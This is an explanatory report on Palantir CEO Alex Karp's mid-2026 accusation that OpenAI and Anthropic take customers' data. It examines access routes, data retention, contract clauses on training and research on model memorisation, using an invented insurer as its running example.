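# Alex Karp's July 2026 accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic take their customers' data and know-how

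## How companies use frontier models and what can happen to their data

On 1 July 2026 Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, went on the American business channel CNBC and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of taking their customers' data and know-how. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic makes Claude. Both are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) summarised Karp's charge that the labs take a company's private data, its processes and its edge over rivals, and charge it premium rates for tools that often disappoint.

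Whether Karp's accusation is true for a given customer depends on what happens to the customer's text after an employee or a program sends it to a model. That varies with how the company bought access, which model it chose, and sometimes whether somebody clicked a thumbs-down button.

### Alpha, weights and tokens

In finance, alpha is the return an investor earns above the market's. Karp uses the word for the data, processes and know-how that make a business competitive.

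An invented home insurer is the example throughout. Its alpha is in two documents, either of which a competitor would want. The claims manual contains rules such as "pay a burst-pipe claim under $4,000 on a plumber's invoice and photographs" and "send any claim from a policy's first sixty days to an investigator". The pricing method sets out how much to add to a premium for a flat roof, an old boiler or a district with a bad record.

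A model's weights are the numbers inside it that hold what it has learned from data during training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so the insurer has to send its text to a computer that somebody else runs. Other developers publish the weights of their models, which are called open-weight models, and customers can run these on their own machines. Karp also accused the labs of stealing customers' "weights", which seems odd because most customers have none. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data*, Tom's Hardware interpreted "weights and alpha" together as a customer's business processes, the links between its data, and the data itself.

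Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and labs bill by them. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters of English. Suppose the insurer sends 40,000 characters, or about 10,000 tokens, with each claim to cover the relevant chapters of the manual, some pricing rules and the claim file. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5.1, a top model with limited availability, so the prompt costs ten cents and a 1,000-token reply costs five. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working that the customer pays for but often doesn't see. If the model writes 3,000 of those before it answers, they add fifteen cents and double the bill for the claim to thirty cents.

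### Four ways to reach a model

The simplest way to use a frontier model at work is through a consumer account, as when an insurance adjuster pastes a claim into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account. The insurer is then not a party to the agreement, and the adjuster's own settings govern what the lab may do with the data. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on content from such accounts unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that the company may use a consumer's chats if the user has allowed it, sent feedback or joined a testing programme, or if its systems have flagged the conversation for a safety review. This is the worst option for a firm with trade secrets, and an employee can choose it without asking anyone.

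A business plan, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for Work, gives staff much the same chat window under a contract with their employer. An administrator controls some settings. By default, neither lab trains on what business customers send or receive, though a customer of either can permit it.

Through the lab's own API (application programming interface), the insurer's claims software sends text directly to the lab's computers and gets text back, without anyone typing into a chat window. The lab doesn't train on this data by default either. OpenAI invites API customers to share their inputs and outputs, and uses what they share to spot usage patterns, measure quality and inform later training.

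The last route is through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing and resells the labs' models. This often keeps the lab from seeing the customer's text. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models through a service named Bedrock, and its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter. AWS's *Data retention* adds that AWS shares no customer content with model makers today. For access to Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which belong to Anthropic's most capable group of models, called Mythos-class, Anthropic requires that human review be possible. AWS therefore keeps the prompts and answers for a time, and AWS staff may read them.

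The other two big clouds have different arrangements, which vary by model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself in its Foundry service and says that prompts are not available to OpenAI. But according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates Claude in that service, whether the model runs on Microsoft's hardware or Anthropic's, and the Fable models run only on Anthropic's. Google Cloud requires more for the strongest models. Its abuse-monitoring page, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, states that to use Claude Fable 5, customers must agree to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

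Using a cloud provider doesn't by itself answer Karp's accusation, because Anthropic's access to the data depends on the provider. If an insurer sends a claim to Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic can access the text, but it can't if the insurer uses Bedrock.

### What leaves the insurer

When the insurer handles a burst-pipe claim through the API, its software builds a prompt from the manual, the pricing rules and the claim file, and sends all of it to the provider. Serving a request does not change the model's weights, so the model does not learn from it and the software has to send the manual again with each later claim. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning they store no prompts or replies.

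Information that the insurer never includes in a prompt stays within the company. This covers a good deal, such as the years of loss records its actuaries used to price insurance for flat roofs, or the fraud case that led to the sixty-day rule.

The model may then need more information. If the insurer has set it up as an agent, a model that can use software tools, it can request the policyholder's earlier claims. The insurer's system looks them up and sends them back as further input. Each lookup reveals a few records, and a long series of lookups also reveals the order in which a good adjuster checks things, which may not be in the manual.

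The model's reply wrongly recommends payment. An experienced adjuster sees from the photographs that the pipe had leaked for months, and the policy excludes slow leaks. Whether her correction leaves the company depends on where she makes it. If she overrules the decision in the insurer's own claims system, the lab receives nothing. If the insurer's engineers turn her reasoning into a new rule in the manual, the insurer sends it to the lab with every later prompt. If she explains the mistake to the model in a chat window, she sends her explanation to the lab as another prompt.

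The chat window also has the thumbs-down button. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers business customers, states that clicking it stores the entire conversation for up to five years, and that Anthropic may use the conversation to train models and to "study user behavior". An administrator can switch the button off. Anthropic detaches the conversation from the user's and the customer's identifiers before using it, and leaves out raw material from connected sources such as Google Drive unless someone has copied it into the chat. These steps protect the adjuster's privacy, but they do less to protect the insurer's alpha, because a rule about slow leaks is just as useful without the adjuster's or insurer's name.

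Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also stressed corrections when he joined the argument in mid-July. Nolan quotes him as writing that models learn from "exhaust", by which he meant the prompts people write, the tools agents use and above all the corrections people make. Nolan points out that Microsoft sells the remedy Nadella went on to recommend. Nadella's sentence leaves out that a model learns from a correction only if the lab later trains on it.

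### Four things that "taking data" can mean

Much of the quarrel comes from using one verb for four different acts.

The least that can happen to a customer's data is processing, in which a computer reads the prompt and produces the reply. No customer of a hosted model can avoid this, however strict its contract. Even under zero data retention, the provider must process each request, but it keeps no prompts or answers afterward, apart from stated exceptions. For example, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, prompts to OpenAI's leading models may still stay in working memory for up to a day under this arrangement to speed up later requests, though Google never writes them to disk.

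Retention means keeping a copy of the data after the request is over. Labs and cloud providers do it largely to look for abuse, though some product features, such as chat history, also need it. While a claims manual is stored, a reviewer can read it, a thief can steal it, and a court can order the provider to hand it over. None of this is possible once the copy is gone. Retention doesn't itself change a model, but a lab that wants to train on text later has to keep it at least for a while.

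When people hear that a lab "took" their data, most think of the lab training a model on it. Anthropic tells consumers that models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. So if the insurer's manual were used in training, a rival could not simply retrieve it. The likelier harm is that the next model would handle burst pipes a little better for every insurer that pays for it, and the first insurer would lose its advantage. A model could still repeat some text verbatim. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training material, a precaution that would be pointless if models never repeated anything.

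A lab's staff can also learn from how customers use its models. They may notice that insurers send a great many claims, see where the model fails, and build a claims product. They can do this without changing the model's weights, so a promise not to train does not by itself rule it out. They might not even need to read a prompt. For Claude hosted on Microsoft's hardware, Anthropic keeps usage and billing data on its own systems, separate from prompts and replies. Such records could show that one insurer's traffic had tripled since the spring, but not the sixty-day rule. How much a lab can learn about a customer's business therefore depends on how much access its staff have to the prompts and replies.

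Each of these four acts needs separate evidence, because a lab could have done one without doing another. The report covers training first, then retention, then learning from customers to compete with them. It discusses processing alongside Palantir's remedy, because the only way to keep a lab's or a cloud's computers from processing a prompt is to run the model somewhere else.

### Palantir, partner and rival

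Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data so that its staff, and more recently AI models, can act on it. According to SmarterX's *Palantir's CEO Just Declared War on the Frontier AI Labs*, Karp founded the company in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and three others, and the CIA's venture capital arm was an early backer. Palantir's main data platform is Foundry. Its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects models to a customer's operations, and a layer called Ontology sits between the model and the customer's data.

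Palantir became known for its government work, but American businesses now bring it more revenue than the American government does. *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that this happened for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, when businesses brought in $984 million and the government $953 million. The invented insurer is the kind of customer Palantir is now winning.

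Palantir runs frontier models built by other companies rather than building its own. *Supported LLMs*, Palantir's list of the models available on its platform, includes dozens from OpenAI and Anthropic, which reach Palantir's customers directly from the labs or through cloud providers. Anthropic partnered with Palantir in 2024 to offer Claude to the US Defense Department. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026) described Palantir as the department's main channel to Claude. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews in March 2026.

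This is awkward for Palantir. Its *AIP security and privacy* assures customers that outside model providers do not retain their prompts, do not train on them and have no staff who can see them. Palantir attributes this to technical and contractual guarantees it secures from those providers. If the guarantees hold, a company can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without losing its data to them, at least when Palantir negotiates the terms. Palantir's list of supported models is consistent with the assurance in one respect, since it omits the Fable and Mythos models, for which Anthropic normally requires somebody to keep the prompts. Palantir does not explain the omission.

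Palantir competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers' budgets. Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (2026) reported that Palantir's shares had been under pressure for a year because investors feared that businesses would drop it for off-the-shelf models from the two labs. Palantir answered that those models perform worse and steal customers' private data, which the labs dispute. Karp's CNBC interview accompanied a new product with the chipmaker Nvidia for customers who want to control their own AI. The insurer could buy Claude from Anthropic and have its own engineers connect it to the claims system, and Palantir would earn nothing. Or it could buy Palantir's platform and use Claude through it. Anthropic would still sell the tokens, but the insurer's administrators could switch to another company's model from a control panel.

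## What Karp alleged

Karp made his accusation in a series of television interviews between June and early August 2026, and it grew as he repeated it. In June he said mainly that the labs' products don't work. On 1 July he gave the version that drew the headlines, speaking much of it in the voice of an unnamed customer. By August he was saying that the labs had "distilled" everyone's intellectual property.

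### The complaint in June

On 10 June Karp discussed the frontier labs in an interview with CNBC's Sara Eisen at Palantir. In *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026 (1080p HD)* (2026), a transcript on the website CEOInterviews.AI, he tells Eisen that "enterprises are fed up because this doesn't work" and that their frustration drives Palantir's commercial business. According to crypto.news, which drew on CNBC's report, he also said that "every single enterprise" Palantir deals with has such concerns in private. He said many of these customers believe that the labs don't understand their businesses and that some labs care too much about "tokenmaxxing", or treating heavy use of AI as if it were productive work.

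In CEOInterviews.AI's summary of the whole conversation, Karp calls the labs' products a "complete farce" for difficult business and military work. The summary includes no accusation that the labs take customers' data. Karp did mention data when praising his own company's products, because some software has to run on a customer's premises for the customer to keep control of its data. But his criticism of the labs in June was that their products were poor.

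### Palantir's nine points

On Tuesday 30 June, the day before the main interview, Palantir posted nine numbered points about "AI sovereignty" on X. Sovereign AI is AI run so that the customer, not the model's maker, controls the data, the weights and the computers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Palantir CEO Slams OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Token Economy* quotes the opening point, in which Palantir warns that an institution without sovereignty leaves its future choices to others "who are likely to exploit it for their gain and your loss". Palantir is predicting how suppliers will behave, not reporting anything that OpenAI or Anthropic has done.

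Palantir's second point, "data retention is your treasure", means that customers should keep their own data and not let a lab retain it. The consultancy Artefact paraphrases Palantir's reasoning as saying that a company that transfers its data gives away both its present edge and the raw material for its next one.

The third point is about tokenmaxxing, which Palantir calls "the addictive feeling of false progress". The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* reports that Palantir argued heavy token use rewards throwaway scripts over solid software, and hinted that companies selling tokens have a reason for refusing to charge by value. The fourth point is about weights and helps explain the strangest phrase in the next day's interview. The fifth is that customers don't have to choose between sovereignty and alpha. In the last four, Palantir advises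 institutions to keep politics out of technical decisions, value real expertise, learn from organisations that perform under pressure, and trust suppliers with a record of being right, among which it plainly counts itself.

### The interview of 1 July

Karp appeared on Squawk Box, CNBC's morning programme, to discuss a new product with Nvidia. The interview lasted 20 minutes, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026). *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript of about the first seven and a half minutes.

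In his first answer, Karp said that Palantir's clients were unhappy with the frontier labs and had lost trust in them. When the interviewer asked him to explain, he said that a language model becomes valuable to a business or an army only with an "application layer" such as Palantir's Ontology. He said that Ontology keeps the model from "caching your data and replicating your business" and from taking secrets.

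Karp was speaking for himself here. He implied that a model without Ontology might do these things, but he didn't describe how.

He then named the people he meant, "Sam and Dario" (Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), and said he wasn't "throwing shade" at them. He added, as his own view, that "something has gone completely wrong." Next he described what he called the basic view among American enterprises. By his account, these companies expect to waste their time with tokens, and each thinks, "I'm going to get no value and they're going to get my IP."

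The interviewer said this sounded like shade. Karp answered, "this is reporting", and acknowledged that he was profiting from the situation. He then asked on behalf of private companies, among other things, why a lab should get access to their data and why those companies shouldn't control the weights. He said customers want to own "the means of production" and don't want buying tokens to transfer their alpha to somebody else.

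Karp also asked why the labs charge for tokens if their products are so valuable. If he could make a customer a billion dollars tomorrow, he said, he would ask for 30 per cent of it. A little later he defined the "true cost" of a model as "what you make minus what you lose", where the loss is the value of the business itself. That formula describes a net gain, not a cost, but he evidently meant that a customer should deduct both the token bill and any lost alpha from whatever the model earns.

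Karp also conceded, though few headlines reported it, that a customer could get a safe arrangement "with a frontier closed model too" if it gets answers to basic questions, such as whether the lab keeps the data and will enter the customer's business. On this account, a company can use GPT or Claude without losing anything if the terms are right. It would have been hard for him to say otherwise, since Palantir sells access to both.

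Karp next turned to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He asked whether the department or the lab would control the weights of a model used in a classified setting, and then whether the country would "outsource the battlefield" to the consensus view in Silicon Valley, which he called "effing insane".

In the most quoted passage, which came next, Karp said that people at every enterprise he deals with are "livid", but that many of them don't want to complain in public and leave it to him. He impersonated them telling him that they are paying for tokens that create no value and that "these people are stealing the weights and alpha of my business". When the host said that he sounded angry, Karp replied that he was channelling the voice of American business.

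### Whose words the headlines carried

Television viewers could hear that Karp was acting out a customer's complaint, but readers depended on how each outlet framed his words. Quartz (2026) presented the line about lost IP as Karp had, as the prevailing attitude among American businesses. Axios likewise wrote that chief executives were privately telling Karp they got "no value".

Other outlets presented the imagined customer's words as Karp's own. SmarterX printed the sentence about stealing weights and alpha as Karp's "core accusation", although the words "my business" in it are the customer's. Tom's Hardware replaced "my business" with "their customers'" in square brackets, and its headline attributed to Karp the claim that AI companies steal customers' data. Battelle Media's *Who Stole My Alpha?* (2026) put "stealing our alpha" in quotation marks, which doesn't appear in the transcript,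 and added Google to the accused. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East instead left out part of the accusation, ending its quotation at the wasted tokens, just before the customer says that the labs will get his IP.

Reports also differ on what Karp called "effing insane". In the transcript he says it about the battlefield, and Tom's Hardware also connects the phrase with defence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and Zhao Ying's *狂喷大模型巨头！Palantir CEO* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, apply it to the two labs' token-based business.

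The "wealth tax" is harder to interpret. Speaking as a customer, Karp said the labs were creating a wealth tax that would start with billionaires and wouldn't help the poor. SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026) took this to mean the high prices that businesses pay for AI. Karp more likely meant an actual tax, since he told the people at the table that they would all end up paying it and blamed it on the labs overselling their models. In the June interview he had predicted that Senator Bernie Sanders's wish to take 50 per cent would look modest within two years. He seems to be arguing that the labs' boasts about replacing workers will provoke voters into punishing the rich, which is a political forecast unrelated to customers' data.

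Karp attributed the claim of theft to customers, so his remarks are direct evidence only that customers say this to him. But he also called the situation "absolutely a problem" for the country and warned in his own voice that a business's alpha could transfer to a model. It is fair to call the charge his, as long as the reader knows that he offered it as an account of what others believe.

### From "stealing" to "distilled"

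Karp repeated the argument on Fox Business on 27 July and returned to CNBC with it in early August, after Palantir had published its second-quarter results. CX Today reported revenue of $1.9 billion for the quarter, 93 per cent more than a year earlier. On the earnings call Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue and legal officer, attributed part of the commercial growth to customers' demand for AI sovereignty, which he described as owning the definitions of an enterprise's data, logic, actions and security. A customer may want to own these things just to be able to change suppliers, whether or not AI companies are taking its data or know-how.

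In August, Karp used the word "distilled". In AI research, distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Karp can't have meant this literally, because a claims manual is not a model. The natural reading is that he was accusing the labs of extracting what their customers know and putting it into their own models, which they could do only by training on it.

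The claim that the labs have distilled everyone's intellectual property goes further than the one Karp made in July, because it means that this has already happened, and to everyone. On 1 July the customers feared that the labs were "going to get" their IP, or complained of a theft in progress, and Karp himself spoke of alpha that could transfer "tomorrow". Part of the broader claim is well supported if "everyone" includes writers and publishers. Kahn (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI*, notes that the labs trained on vast amounts of copyrighted material and now compete with publications as sources of information. But that doesn't establish whether the labs have also taken the claims data that insurers send through an API under contract.

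### Claims that can be checked

Karp ran several claims together, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

Karp said that tokens bring no value. A single customer that earns more from a model than it pays to use it would disprove the literal claim, and Kahn mentions companies that report gains in software development and customer service. It is plausible that many businesses get less than they expected for the price, and each business can check this against its own accounts.

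Karp's argument from pricing adds little to his case. If the insurer's claim costs thirty cents in tokens and the model saves five dollars of an adjuster's time, the lab would collect $1.50 at Karp's 30 per cent, five times what it now charges. The current price would then be a good deal for the insurer, not a sign that the product is worthless. Karp has a point about risk, because the insurer pays the thirty cents even when the model wrongly recommends payment, whereas under his scheme the lab would earn nothing for a failed task. But Kahn observes that a customer worried about losing its know-how should worry more if the lab performs whole tasks for it.

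Karp also claimed that customers' data goes back to the lab. If this means only that the lab processes the data, it is true and unremarkable for anyone who calls a lab's API. The dispute is about retention, which Karp raised by asking where data is "cached". Retention arrangements differ so much between customers that no statement about "every single enterprise" can be right.

To capture a company's alpha, a lab must do more than store a copy of it. Suppose a lab holds the insurer's rule about investigating claims from a policy's first sixty days. The insurer loses its edge only if the lab learns the rule in a usable form and a competitor then benefits. Karp suggested two ways this could happen. The alpha might pass into the model through training, or the lab might "enter our business" and become a rival itself. To become a rival, the lab would need people who understand insurance well enough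 to sell it.

His warning about the battlefield is about control, which doesn't depend on whether a lab keeps its customers' data. A lab that deleted every prompt on arrival could still refuse to let an army use its model for some purpose. One can check who holds the weights of a military model and what the supplier's terms forbid. Whether elected governments or engineers should decide such things is a political question, and answering it wouldn't help the insurer learn anything about its manual.

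Karp's claims are also hard to reconcile. He says the labs' products are a farce that creates no value, but also that one of them could absorb a company's alpha tomorrow and leave its owner with "no business, no job". These could both be true if a model handles insurance claims poorly today but would handle them well after training on a thousand insurers' corrections. But the danger would then be gradual, and it would depend on whether the labs train on those corrections.

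### What it could mean to steal weights

The insurer rents Claude or GPT by the token. It has no weights, so what could a lab steal?

Some customers do have their own weights. An insurer could fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on the insurer's past claims until the weights reflected how its best adjusters decide. Anyone who copied those weights would have a good part of the insurer's judgement. If the insurer kept the model on its own machines, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no access to it. The risk is greater if a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's computers, because the provider then holds weights shaped by the customer's data. But Karp was talking about people who pay for tokens, and he didn't mention fine-tuning in this passage.

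Palantir's fourth point, which begins "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate," offers a better reading. In the rest of the point, which Zhao's report gives in Chinese, Palantir describes weights as the essence of knowledge that an institution has accumulated through long effort, and argues that letting others control them lets those others transfer the institution's alpha to themselves. Artefact paraphrases this as a point about fine-tuned weights, which it calls institutional memory. NVIDIA, Palantir's partner in the new product, uses similar language in its announcement, *Open Models, Closed Environments*, which promises agencies ownership of "the weights that encode their operational knowledge".

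So "your weights", in Palantir's usage, are the weights that contain what you know, whichever company's computers they sit on. If a lab trained its next model on the insurer's manual, some of the lab's own weights would encode the insurer's rules, and Karp's customer could say with some justification that the lab had taken them. On this reading, stealing the weights and stealing the alpha both mean training on what the customer knows. If the lab doesn't train on the manual, its weights contain nothing of the insurer's, and "your weights" doesn't apply.

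Karp may also be making a milder complaint. His customers ask why they shouldn't control the weights, and a company that rents a model for five years will have paid a great deal and still have no model of its own. That could be a good reason to buy something else, and Palantir sells an alternative, but renting out a model without handing over the weights isn't theft.

### The questions and the evidence

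Karp thought customers should ask a supplier who owns the data, where it is cached, whether the prompts are secure, whether anything is transferred to the supplier and kept, and whether the supplier will enter the customer's business. Tom's Hardware adds a concern about services that rely on third parties, which might not have the same contractual obligations.

These are good questions, and a supplier's answers would be more useful than Karp's generalisations. The ownership question is weaker than it looks, because a contract can say that the insurer owns its manual and still let the supplier learn from it. In the transcript, Karp also doesn't ask outright whether the supplier trains on the data, although most of his accusation depends on that. The insurer should ask this directly, and ask separately about prompts, corrections and feedback. It should ask Palantir all the same questions.

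Karp offered private conversations as evidence. In the transcript he names no customer, cites no contract, and describes no incident in which a company's know-how turned up in a lab's model or product. He said the people he had spoken to prefer not to speak in public. This is believable, since a company may not want to quarrel with a supplier it depends on, but it also means that nobody can question them. They are also Palantir's customers, and people who chose Palantir are more likely than most to distrust the labs, or at least to tell Karp that they do. Karp dismissed the labs' assurances in advance. Tom's Hardware quotes him describing Silicon Valley's attitude as "you can trust me because I never lied", which he called "B.S."

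Even if all those conversations took place as he described, they would support some of his claims much better than others. An insurer knows what it spent on tokens and can estimate what it got back, so a hundred executives' reports of poor returns are worth taking seriously. But the same executives can't see what a lab trained on last month or which of its staff read their prompts, so their belief that it is taking their alpha shows only how little they trust it.

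## What the contracts say about training on customer data

OpenAI and Anthropic both commit in their published standard terms not to train on business data by default. If either lab were doing what Karp describes to an API customer who hadn't agreed to it, the lab would be in breach of contract. Customers can't look inside the labs to check whether they comply.

OpenAI's Services Agreement covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms and records changes to them. Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service cover the API and Claude for Work, and were still dated 17 June 2025 when ConductAtlas checked them in October 2026.

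### Who owns the prompts and the answers

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement defines Input as what the customer and its users send to the service, Output as what comes back, and Customer Content as both together. An edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adapted for American government buyers defines these terms in nearly the same way. The insurer's manual, pricing rules and claim files are Input once its software sends them, and the model's recommendation to pay is Output. Reasoning tokens and feedback fit these definitions less clearly.

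Under both contracts, the customer keeps its rights in the Input and owns the Output. Each lab also assigns the customer its rights, "if any", in the Output. ConductAtlas' *Output Ownership and No Model Training* points out that this assignment may be worth little, since the law may not recognise copyright in machine-written text. Another OpenAI clause is more useful to the insurer. It gives OpenAI no intellectual property rights in Customer Content, and OpenAI counts trade secrets among those rights. A claims manual is much more likely to be a trade secret than to have a valuable copyright.

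Customers own the answers they get, but OpenAI warns that other users may get similar answers and own those. If a rival sends in a similar burst-pipe claim and gets the same recommendation, the insurer can't object. The insurer has to rely on the training clause to keep its methods out of the model that both companies rent.

### The ban on training

OpenAI promises to use Customer Content only as necessary to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It also promises that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer "explicitly agrees". ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training* recorded this wording on 9 July 2026, eight days after Karp's interview.

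Anthropic's version is a single sentence, which ConductAtlas captured in May 2026. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services."

Anthropic's position is much the same as OpenAI's, although its main promise has no "unless". The exception is in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which override the main terms where the two conflict. They allow Anthropic to train on a customer's data if the customer turns on a setting that permits it. Anthropic may also train on a customer's data when the customer orders a fine-tuned model, provided the training is solely for that customer's use.

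The list of permitted uses in OpenAI's clause is at least as important as the promise after it not to use customer data to "improve the Services".

"Services" here means OpenAI's products for businesses and developers, so a lawyer might argue that training a consumer model on the insurer's manual doesn't improve those products. But that training still isn't allowed, because it is not on the list of permitted uses.

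"Prevent abuse" is the loosest item on the list. If OpenAI trained a filter on customers' prompts to recognise malware requests, it would be preventing abuse but arguably also improving its service, and the standard wording doesn't make clear which promise would take precedence. The insurer has little to fear from this, since a filter trained to recognise misuse wouldn't learn how to settle a claim.

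Both labs also treat Customer Content as the customer's confidential information, which they may use only to exercise their rights and perform their duties under the contract. Training on it without permission would therefore also breach the confidentiality clause.

OpenAI has agreed to stronger wording for the American government. In an edition that the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI also promises not to use Customer Content "to train any models" or "otherwise for commercial advantage" without the customer's agreement, apart from work such as fine-tuning done solely for that customer. A private company with some bargaining power should ask for the same wording, because it explicitly covers training as well as other commercial uses.

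The standard promises have changed. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* ruled out using Customer Content to improve its services, with no exception for customers who agreed. Anthropic's ban covered only content from "paid Services" in its 2024 *Commercial Terms of Service*, and became broader when later terms dropped the word "paid". OpenAI dates its no-training policy for the API to 1 March 2023, so the policy gives no assurance about text that customers sent before then.

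### An employee's own account

Consumers get weaker promises. OpenAI's consumer terms let it use people's content to "develop, and improve" its services (ConductAtlas, 2026). Users can opt out of training, but only for new conversations. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate control for training on the full environments it works in.

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would begin training on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allowed it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company later postponed the change from 28 September to 8 October. If consumers allow training, Anthropic keeps their data for five years.

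Anthropic describes training on users' data as something they choose to allow, but the contract is a better guide for employers. The clause that ConductAtlas quotes permits training "unless you opt out", and the exceptions for feedback and safety reviews allow it even after a user opts out.

Suppose an adjuster who hasn't opted out of training pastes four pages of her employer's claims manual into her personal Claude account. The insurer's contract with Anthropic doesn't cover that chat, so Anthropic can train on the pages without breaching it. The adjuster may well have broken her own agreement with the insurer, but disciplining her won't remove the pages from a training set.

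It is easier to mistake which terms apply with coding tools. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people who use Claude Code through a personal plan, and its commercial terms to people who use it through the API or Claude for Work. If two of the insurer's engineers used Claude Code on the same claims software, one through a personal plan and the other through Claude for Work, Anthropic could train on the first engineer's sessions but not the second's.

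A work login doesn't always help either. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude OpenAI Academy, a learning site, from the business contract even when someone signs in with a workspace account. Under the same terms, an employee who puts the manual into a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, and shares that GPT gives OpenAI a licence to copy, modify and distribute the contents. The licence doesn't mention training, and OpenAI needs some such permission to offer people's GPTs to the public, but the wording doesn't distinguish between sharing with the public and sharing with colleagues. The *Service terms* override the Services Agreement where the two conflict.

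### Businesses that agree to share

OpenAI gives some API customers free tokens in return for their data. In a 2025 notice, *Good News! Extended*, it offered up to a million tokens a day on its larger models and ten million on its smaller ones, with a quarter of those amounts for customers in the lowest usage tiers. The offer covers only traffic that the customer shares, and it excludes fine-tuned models and tool use.

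This would be a poor trade for the insurer. Each claim in the earlier example used about 14,000 tokens, including reasoning, so a million tokens would cover about 71 claims. Even at thirty cents a claim, the earlier estimate for one of Anthropic's top models, the insurer would save about $21 a day. In return, OpenAI could train on the insurer's manual. The same offer might make sense for a start-up testing a chatbot on made-up questions.

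Claim files pose another problem because they contain a lot of personal data. Where American privacy laws apply, OpenAI (2025) promises in the data processing addendum to its contract not to give customers "monetary or other valuable consideration" in exchange for personal data. Free tokens look a lot like valuable consideration. The insurer should keep policyholders' details out of anything it shares under the offer, or get OpenAI to explain how the offer is consistent with the addendum.

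Anthropic's equivalent is the Development Partner Program. Customers that join let Anthropic use their data in connection with its products, including for training. The *Service Specific Terms* provide no payment or discount in return.

In both cases, a setting can remove the contract's main protection. ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI's clause doesn't define explicit agreement, and advises companies to check whether anything they have accepted could qualify. The insurer should find out who can change its sharing settings and keep a record of how they are set.

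### How training would carry the insurer's know-how

If someone at the insurer has turned sharing on, a lab that wanted to use the data would collect the logged prompts, answers and corrections, remove names, and discard duplicates and junk. It would then make training examples from the rest.

The manual can be used for training without any changes. The training program gives the model the text up to some point, has it predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the real text. After "pay a burst-pipe claim under", the model might give "$4,000" a one-in-a-thousand chance. The program then adjusts the model's weights very slightly to make "$4,000" more likely. It does this for every token in the manual and for trillions of tokens from other sources.

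Corrections are more useful because they pair a wrong answer with a better one. When the experienced adjuster explains that a pipe had leaked for months, the lab gets the claim, the model's mistaken advice to pay and her reasons for refusing. The lab can then train the model to favour her answer over its own. One example would change very little, but thousands from many insurers could teach a model to look for rot and staining before accepting that a pipe has burst.

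The lab then sells the new model to everyone. A rival with less experienced adjusters sends it photographs of a rotten floor and gets back a recommendation not to pay. The rival has never seen the manual and hasn't copied anything, but it now makes a decision that used to require the first insurer's best staff. OpenAI tells users that training on their content makes its models better at their particular problems and improves the models' general abilities. The second benefit is bad for a company whose edge is handling a particular problem better than its rivals.

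The ban prevents this by keeping the insurer's logs out of the training set. It doesn't stop a lab from teaching its model the same skill another way, such as by hiring retired adjusters to write examples. Both labs' confidentiality clauses exempt information the lab develops independently. If the next Claude is good at spotting slow leaks, that alone won't show that Anthropic trained on anyone's insurance claims.

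### Memorising a rule and learning a skill

A model can reliably reproduce the $4,000 limit only by memorising it, because the number is arbitrary, but it can learn to spot a slow leak without storing any one claim. Researchers have measured memorisation fairly directly.

In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Some were trained on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. These models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they reached that capacity. With more text, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

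At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens and divided its capacity evenly among them, the insurer's 10,000-token prompt would get about 19 bits, enough for between two and three letters. This estimate is rough because the model is larger than those Morris and colleagues tested, but it shows why a large model can't store a copy of everything it trains on.

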